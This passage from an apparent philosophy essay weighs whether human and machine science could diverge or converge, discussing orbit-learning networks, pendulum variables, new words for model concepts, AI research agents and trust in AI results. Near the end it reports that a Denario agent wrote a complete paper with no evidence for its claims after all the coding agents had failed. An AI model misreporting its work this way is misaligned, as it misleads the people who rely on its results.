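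Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates instead. Small errors then built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, but adding some random noise to the training data largely cured this. The researchers then varied how many positions the network could look back on, and checked how accurately they could read different quantities from the numbers inside it:

| Positions available | Accuracy for force | Accuracy for the shape of the ellipse | Errors in predicted orbits |
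|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Larger |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Smaller |

A network with access to 100 positions apparently fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler might have done, while a network with access to only two calculated something very close to Newton's gravitational force.

Two positions are enough because Newton's laws give the next one, to a good approximation, from

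next = 2 × present − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose the sun is at (0, 0) and a planet has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a time step of 0.2. Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). In the units of this experiment, the acceleration at that distance is 1 towards the sun, which shifts the planet by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04. It therefore arrives at (0.980, 0.199), as it should on a circular orbit.

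This result illustrates pluralism well, because the same type of network, trained on the same kind of orbits, arrived at two accounts with different strengths. The Keplerian network predicts orbits better because it is less sensitive to noise, while the Newtonian one represents the force more accurately. However, the two accounts are not incommensurable. Physicists derive Kepler's ellipses from Newton's law, so a convergent realist can treat the Keplerian account as a consequence of the Newtonian one. The networks' concepts also overlapped, since each network contained a fair approximation of the quantities that the other represented best.

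The Newtonian network did not discover the law entirely by itself either. The researchers tried a limit of two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need no more, and they knew that force was the quantity to look for. Their sun always had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass.

Liu and colleagues looked for force inside the network, whereas the earlier team examined how a network handles new tasks. A network can contain a quantity without using it. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with a Newtonian model could cope with situations unlike any in its training data, and the inductive bias probe would be a good way to test this.

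### How many variables describe a pendulum?

In the orbit experiments, people had already decided to describe a planet by its coordinates. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, gave their program only video and had it estimate how many quantities were needed to describe what was moving. One of the systems they tested was a double pendulum, in which one arm swings from the end of another. Physicists describe it with four variables, the angle of each arm and the speed at which each angle changes.

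One frame of the video contains 49,152 numbers. The program first learned to predict the next frames from a much shorter description. Each moment of the video then corresponds to a point in an abstract space, and the researchers estimated how many dimensions the points fill. If the points lie on a line, doubling the distance from one of them takes in twice as many neighbours. On a flat sheet it takes in four times as many, and in general

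number of neighbours ∝ (distance)ᵈ

where d is the number of dimensions. If doubling the distance takes in 26 times as many neighbours, d is about 4.7, because 2⁴·⁷ ≈ 26.

According to the magazine Cosmos, the program's answer for the double pendulum was 4.7, which the team considered "close enough" to four. The nearest whole number is five, but Chen and colleagues rounded to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. That pairing is a fact from human physics, so the program did not find the number four on its own.

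A second network then reduced the description to four variables. They were not the textbook ones, and Columbia Engineering (2022) announced that its roboticists had discovered "alternative physics". To compare the two sets, the researchers trained another small network to convert the program's variables into the textbook angles and speeds. Its errors were about 10 degrees for each angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the two speeds. A simpler way of reducing the video to four numbers gave much larger errors, so the program's variables contained much of the textbook information. The remaining errors could mean that the variables lacked some of that information or that the conversion was imperfect.

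"Alternative physics" overstates the result, because different sets of variables can describe the same physics. A surveyor can locate a tree by how far north and east it is, or by its distance and direction. Anyone can convert one pair of numbers into the other, so the two descriptions are not different theories. Chen and colleagues themselves say that even an ordinary pendulum has no unique right set of variables.

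Later researchers obtained more orderly variables by requiring them to change smoothly. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes the variables produced without this requirement as highly disorganised. With it, the double pendulum's variables followed smooth paths, which are easier to analyse. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) reports an estimate of 4.02 dimensions for the double pendulum, compared with 3.52 from the earlier method. For a single pendulum, one of the new variables fell steadily as the angle of the arm rose. However, the paper notes that its variables do not correspond directly to the standard human ones.

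The number of variables is evidence for convergence. Programs that had not been taught physics gave estimates near four, and the estimates got closer to four as the method improved. A pluralist can reply that the pendulum does not determine which four variables to use, and that the later variables look more familiar partly because researchers asked for smoothness, which people like. A monist can accept this too, because the choice between sets of variables is a matter of convenience as long as each set can be converted into the other.

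### New words for machine concepts

Chess players and AlphaZero share a board, so the grandmasters could learn from examples without a common vocabulary. People may need one in other fields. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for machine concepts that people want to learn and for human concepts that they want to teach machines. They argue that familiar words mislead researchers. For example, researchers gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a number inside one network that rose and fell with the mood of a text. The name suggests that the network has the human concept of sentiment. Cavendish made a similar complaint in 1787 about chemical names that assumed Lavoisier's theory.

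A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. To teach it a new word, the researchers add an empty entry to its vocabulary and write prompts that use the word, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They then adjust only the new word's numbers until the model is more likely to give the preferred answers than the rejected ones. Since nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

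They tried this with Gemma, a small Google model. One new word was supposed to mean variety. When they asked Gemma repeatedly for a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always said 5 or 7. Someone guessing at random has a chance of

1 − (8/9)ⁿ

of hitting a particular number within n guesses, which is 69 per cent after ten. Gemma's average chance was only about 20 per cent after a hundred guesses, but the new word improved it greatly.

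That word taught the model a human concept, and a second word was meant to teach people one of the model's. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a new word for "good" on the answers it scored highest and lowest. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for answers that were extremely not "good". Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was extremely not "good", and refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers. A person could learn something about the model's standards this way, but the difference in scores is small, and people already recognize a refusal to help as a bad answer.

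Hewitt and colleagues reject the view that larger models will automatically share human concepts. They expect the concepts of superhuman systems to move further from human ones, because such systems will be able to do things that people cannot. The chess study offers some support, but a convergent realist would say that a better player may have reached a more accurate view of the same game. Hewitt and colleagues also grant that people might be able to describe any machine concept in existing language, though only at great length. Their case for new words therefore rests mainly on convenience and doesn't require incommensurability.

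In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a new word that made a later version of Gemma answer in a single sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms, its list included "lack". The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because they influence the model in ways people would not expect. A model's account of its own word is therefore an uncertain translation, which people may need to test against what the model does. They can still use the new word to get short answers, much as people in one of Galison's trading zones can exchange goods without agreeing on what the goods mean.

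## Could human and machine science coexist? Arguments from 2004 to 2026

AlphaZero and the orbit networks each did one job that people had chosen. A machine science would be much larger and would need its own questions, methods and body of results. People would have to decide whether to learn from it, leave it alone or let it replace theirs. Philosophers were discussing this possibility in the early 2000s, when few such machines existed.

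### Instruments that reason

In 2004 the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in *Extending Ourselves* that science advances by going beyond people's natural abilities. A telescope strengthens a sense that people already have, while a compass responds to magnetism, which no human sense detects. Humphreys thought computers were extending reasoning as such instruments had extended the senses. He later contrasted a hybrid scenario, in which people and machines do science together, with an automated one, in which machines do all of it. In the hybrid scenario, models have to suit both the computer and its users, whereas machines working alone would not need models that people can follow.

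A small example of the automated scenario already existed. In January 2004 Ross King and colleagues described a "robot scientist" that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to test them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and used the results to choose the next ones.

Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, asked whether science needs theories. Machine learning offers what they call naked predictions, numbers without any account of what exists. They imagine that Newton had failed to find the law of gravity but could have trained a network on astronomical records. The network's version of gravity might fill hundreds of pages with numerical relationships that Newton could not have understood, but the network would still have made predictions. They then imagine a Martian, or a future robot, that is comfortable with those pages. If the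 model is interpretable to the Martian, then interpretability depends on the reader.

They looked for practical reasons to prefer theories and found most of them inconclusive. The most promising was that a theory shows what could happen as well as what does. Take a standard model of an animal population, in which x is the population as a share of its maximum and r is a growth rate:

next year's x = r × x × (1 − x)

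When the growth rate r is 2.9, the population settles at about 0.66. When r is 3.1, it alternates between about 0.56 and 0.76 in successive years. Anyone with the equation can work out that the change comes at r = 3, but a network trained only on populations with r below 3 would have no example of alternation to learn from. Hooker and Hooker suspected that machine learning might never represent such changes accurately, because computers round off their numbers. That is a weak reason, since people use the same computers to solve their equations.

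Their main defence of theories is that people want to know what the world contains and how it works, and value this knowledge apart from its uses. A pluralist would call this a separate aim, which prediction alone does not achieve.

### Two interviews with Chang

Chang has briefly discussed AI in interviews. In *Přemýšlet o věcech různými způsoby* (Chang and Čermák 2023), an interview in Czech, he said that scientists respond creatively to questions they find in their surroundings. He thought that an AI could do this too, as an agent that asked its own questions and answered them in its own way. He did not think that a rerun of science would reach the same end point.

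By December 2025 he was more worried. In *Intervista a Hasok Chang*, he told Campaner and Cerri that people gain genuine understanding only by doing things themselves. He objected to "black boxing", in which people give a question to a machine or a formula and accept the answer uncritically. When the interviewers remarked that he seemed to be describing AI, he answered, "Maybe so."

These remarks are compatible, because a machine science could be possible and people could still lose their own if they stopped practising it. But the remarks are brief, and other writers have done more to extend pluralism to AI. For example, *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) draws on Chang's 2022 book to describe understanding as a practical achievement that comes in degrees. It also suggests that AI may be the first "other intelligence" with which people can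 meaningfully communicate.

### A separate system or a tool in ours?

A system of practice, in Chang's sense, needs both activities and aims. AI systems clearly carry out the activities. *The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) describes cooperating AI agents that propose an idea, search the literature, plan a study, write and run the code, and draft and review a paper. Each paper took about 30 minutes and cost about four dollars. The team judged the papers comparable to what a good undergraduate or beginning graduate student could produce in weeks or a few months. AI has since gone much further in mathematics. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026) reports that AI solved one of the subject's biggest open problems in early September 2026.

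It is harder to say whether these systems have aims. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart gives a reason for treating them as tools or collaborators within human science. He argues that a person understands something in practice if she has the skills to manipulate it successfully for her own goals and is responsible for having gained them. Most people can see an X-ray, but a radiologist who can find a tumour in it has a skill that she learned through deliberate practice, can control, and deserves credit for. Chemists who handled combustion skilfully understood it in this sense, even if they described their goals in terms of phlogiston.

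Stuart denies that current algorithms can have such understanding, because they neither control what they do nor are aware of its consequences. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is not aware of what a protein is. Stuart takes this view from most philosophers in the field and does not try to prove it. In 2024, Barman, Caron and colleagues proposed a different test, which judges people and machines alike by what they can do, such as explaining a phenomenon accurately and working out what would happen if conditions changed. Stuart doubts that behaviour can reveal what a machine represents. The orbit network illustrates the problem, since its nearly perfect predictions did not reveal that it lacked a stable law of force.

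However, a pluralist doesn't have to decide whether a machine deserves credit. The robot scientist's hypotheses, experiments and conclusions fitted together whether or not it was aware of them. Its more relevant limitation was that people chose yeast genes as its subject. Denario's users likewise supply the data and general instructions, and Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues found that the system had difficulty proposing new research questions. People also posed the famous open problems that AI has solved in mathematics. None of these systems clearly meets Chang's condition of asking its own questions.

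A doctoral student often gets her question from her supervisor. She is still doing science, but within her supervisor's system. By the same reasoning, AI research agents have so far joined human science. They would have a better claim to a science of their own if people let them choose their own questions for years.

### Trained on the same library

Even then, agents that had learned from human writing might choose much the same questions as people. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn of scientific monocultures, in which one approach crowds out the rest. Scientists might favour questions that suit AI tools. A psychologist, for instance, might give up long interviews for studies that produce large sets of numbers. Some researchers have also proposed replacing human participants with language models, although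 the models' answers reflect the standpoints of their developers and training data. Scientists in a monoculture may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.

Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues argue that language models might encourage the kind of variety Feyerabend wanted, by connecting distant disciplines and bringing back forgotten ideas. They also argue that models with similar training might lead to "perpetual normal science", in which research only extends accepted theories, because such models favour whatever fits the existing literature. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) also cite Feyerabend in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, and consider protecting a diversity of methods part of governing AI.

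A calculation shows how little a large number of similar systems may add. Suppose that n advisers are equally accurate, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their answers then reduces the error only as much as averaging the answers of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent advisers would. If ρ is 0.8, a thousand AI systems are worth about 1.25 independent ones. Adding one adviser whose errors are unrelated to theirs would help far more than adding another thousand of the same kind, even if that adviser were somewhat less accurate. This is a good argument for keeping human scientists who work in their own way, but it fails if they get their answers from the same AI systems.

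The sociologist James Evans wants AI systems designed to differ from people. In 2023 he and Jamshid Sourati built a program that mapped which scientists had written about which materials and properties. The program could predict discoveries by finding links within easy reach of existing experts. They then reversed this preference and had it look for plausible links that no group of experts was well placed to notice. They called these "alien" hypotheses, which people might not otherwise consider for a long time.

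A program like this could widen what scientists study, but its hypotheses still connect human categories, such as a known compound and a known electrical property. Chemists could test them without learning a new language. A machine that learns with less reliance on human work has a better chance of developing different concepts. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, and some weather models now learn directly from observations, but people still supplied the rules of chess and the weather instruments. Training on human work makes a second system of science less likely but does not rule it out, since human scientists also learn from their predecessors and sometimes break with them.

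### If machines do everything better

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that AI companies are harming the subject by pushing to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve important open problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for their main goal of conceptual understanding and insight (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*).

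A Chinese news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), gives more of the medallists' reasoning. Famous problems have served as landmarks because solving one usually meant finding a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea until students could learn it from a textbook. Some ideas took decades or centuries to become widely used tools. If companies announce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, a solved problem is no longer a sign that mathematicians understand more. The medallists also worried about students, who learn to do research by solving problems.

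More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within about a week. But Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the objections would not age well. He pointed out that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before, such as when they accepted computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large family of symmetries, has a proof thousands of pages long that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI produces, as it sometimes does with human work.

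The medallists could agree with much of this, since they also say that an AI's ideas need mathematicians to develop them. They disagree with Nguyen more about whether the present rush leaves time for that work. The dispute is good evidence that people can want different things from the same theorem, but the companies that want a benchmark and the mathematicians who want insight are both human, so it is not evidence that machines have aims of their own.

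The case is harder if machines also become better at finding and explaining insights. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports a talk in which Tao, one of the signatories, asked mathematicians to assume that AI will soon do a reasonable fraction of their tasks. Mathematicians would then have to think about their goals and values.

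Some writers expect people to keep certain tasks. Ting and colleagues borrow the economist Herbert Simon's distinction between well-structured problems, which have clear goals and methods, and ill-structured ones, which someone must first define. They think AI is much better at well-structured problems. Jimenez and colleagues similarly expect people to create new ways of framing a field while AI explores existing ones. Both views are predictions about the limits of machines and would no longer apply if machines overcame those limits.

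The economic argument for dividing labor still holds when machines are better at everything. Suppose that in a day a machine can prove 100 theorems or write 20 good explanations, and a mathematician can prove one theorem or write one explanation. In the time it takes to write an explanation, the machine could prove five theorems, but the mathematician could prove only one. Together they produce more if she writes explanations and leaves the proofs to the machine. But this gives her a job in the machine's science and no reason to maintain a separate human science. She may lose even that job if running another copy of the machine costs less than her salary.

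The best argument for coexistence is that people cannot delegate their own understanding to a machine, just as a machine that plays the piano for someone does not make her a pianist. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as its residue. Chang similarly wants students to go on learning calculus so that they know what it is like to produce mathematical results. The mathematicians interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* thought that people would still have reasons to do mathematics even if AI became better at every task.

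A monist can accept all this and still expect only one science. People who want to understand nature could study the best theories available, including those that machines discover, just as the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves. Wanting to understand is a reason to keep learning and practising science, but it is a reason to keep a separate set of theories only if people cannot learn the machines' theories.

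### Comprehensible to whom?

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, casts doubt on the assumption that nature is comprehensible to people. Some of her evidence comes from research on the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. In the 1980s neuroscientists found that many of its cells fire fastest when a monkey moves its arm in a particular direction, which differs from cell to cell. To estimate where the arm is going, they drew an arrow in each cell's preferred direction, made it longer the faster the cell was firing, and added up the arrows:

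direction of movement ≈ sum of (firing rate above average × preferred direction)

If a cell that prefers "right" fires 30 times a second above its average and one that prefers "up" fires 10 times above its average, adding arrows of those lengths gives a direction about 18 degrees above the horizontal. A student can learn this rule in a few minutes. Researchers later trained networks that predicted movements more accurately, which matters to a paralysed person using brain signals to move a cursor. But the networks didn't provide a comparably simple rule. Chirimuuta concludes that in such cases scientists have to trade understanding for accuracy. The simple rule may reflect people's need for simplicity as much as the way the brain works.

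For a pluralist, this is a reason to keep both kinds of model, one for moving the cursor and the other for thinking about the brain. If the trade-off is permanent, it is also an objection to the monist view that people will simply learn the machines' science.

But a subject may be comprehensible even if a model of it is not. In Hooker and Hooker's example, the network's representation of gravity takes up hundreds of pages, while Newton described gravity in one line. Researchers can also make some networks easier to understand by training them differently, as Liu and colleagues did with planetary orbits. Chirimuuta's argument is stronger for the brain, because nobody has found a one-line law of the motor cortex. Still, the failure to find a simple theory so far is weak evidence that none exists. Chemists in 1840 could not explain why atoms bond, but quantum mechanics later did.

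A theory too long for one person to comprehend might be within reach of a large team, or of people with better notation, and Hooker and Hooker's Martian would find it easy. Nature could therefore be comprehensible to some minds and not others, in which case human and machine sciences could both be accurate and remain separate.

### One intelligence or many?

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) find a similar division in what AI researchers believe about intelligence. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity that people, animals and machines have to different degrees. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to particular surroundings, with no common scale. When larger AI models do better on many tests, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see only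 improvement on those tests.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of 2007 is a clear example of the realist view. It scores an agent in every possible environment, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

intelligence = sum of (weight of environment × score in it)

Oldenburg and colleagues' main counterexample is the desert ant, which keeps track of the distances and directions it has travelled. After going 30 metres east and 40 metres north, it can head straight for its nest, 50 metres away. In a forest, where obstacles force detours, steering by landmarks works better. Suppose the ant scores 0.9 in the desert and 0.1 in the forest, while an animal that uses landmarks scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the two environments count equally, the ant averages 0.50 and the other animal 0.60. If the desert has a weight of 0.8 and the forest 0.2, the ant averages 0.74 and the other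 animal 0.48. Someone has to choose the weights, and a pluralist can ask why everyone should accept that choice.

The argument fails if one agent does better everywhere, because it then scores higher under any weighting. Pluralists can reply that the ant and the other animal are solving different problems, so nobody can compare them. But Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every strategy that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligent, nearly every surviving species qualifies, and calling a species intelligent explains very little.

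That reply is also less convincing for science than for ants. People and machines that both predict the next eclipse are attempting the same task, and anyone can check which prediction was closer. Neither view of intelligence settles whether there could be several sciences. A community with high general intelligence might keep several theories for different purposes, and very different kinds of minds might all discover the same law of gravity.

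### Trust without full translation

People who want to use a machine's science without fully understanding it need other grounds for trusting it. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people were more willing to trust AI when a task seemed objective, required careful thought or was difficult, and when their workload was heavy. Scientific research fits that description well, but none of these features makes an AI's answers more reliable.

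A good record is better evidence. Hospitals trust experienced radiologists who cannot say exactly how they recognise a tumour, because others can check how often they are right. The same method works for weather forecasts, where the answer arrives within days. But a perfect record still leaves some doubt. If a system fails in 1 per cent of cases, the chance that it will get through 300 cases without a failure is

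0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so even 300 successes in a row cannot comfortably rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent. The calculation also assumes that new cases are like the old ones. A record is least helpful for an unfamiliar problem, or for a prediction about a drug's effects in 30 years.

Mathematicians have a stronger method for some results. If an AI writes its proof in a formal language, a much simpler program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI or follow its reasoning. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. The check provides none of the insight the medallists want, and it can't be used for claims about yeast or galaxies because those depend on measurements.

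Ting and colleagues suggest that astronomers could learn to trust AI as they learned to trust computer simulations. Twenty years ago, some dismissed simulations as not "real" theory. Astronomers now accept them but still check them against observations. But people write the equations for a simulation, so they know what it represents even if they cannot follow every step. The philosopher Boge argues that AI adds another kind of opacity, because it can be unclear what information a network has extracted from its data. Astronomers who do not know what a network has found will have trouble deciding which observations would test it.

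Some philosophers have argued that scientists can trust one another only if they take full responsibility for their tools, and that nobody can do this for a tool whose workings are opaque. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that much AI-based science does not need opaque models, and that people can take responsibility for systems they do not fully understand. Airline pilots, for instance, are responsible for their flights without knowing how every chip in the autopilot works. Responsibility gives people a reason to be careful, but pilots also rely on engineers who have tested the autopilot, and a scientist using a new kind of AI may have no such testing to rely on.

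Jimenez and colleagues want scientific institutions to put more effort into verification. They describe systems in which one agent proposes a model, another looks for faults and a third tests its predictions against data. This can catch many mistakes, but agents built on the same language model may miss the same ones. Denario's agents already checked one another's work. In one Denario study of small ring-shaped proteins, every agent involved in the coding failed, but the writing agent still produced a complete paper with no evidence for its claims.

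The Denario team had more success with an independent check. They closely read an astrophysics paper that Denario had produced, wrote their own code without looking at Denario's, and obtained very similar results. Sigismund Hermbstädt had persuaded the phlogiston chemists in a comparable way in 1793, when he heated calx in front of witnesses, using samples the chemists had supplied. In both cases, the people checking the claim knew what it meant and what would count against it. If a machine's claim used concepts that nobody could translate, people could check its predictions but not repeat the reasoning behind them.
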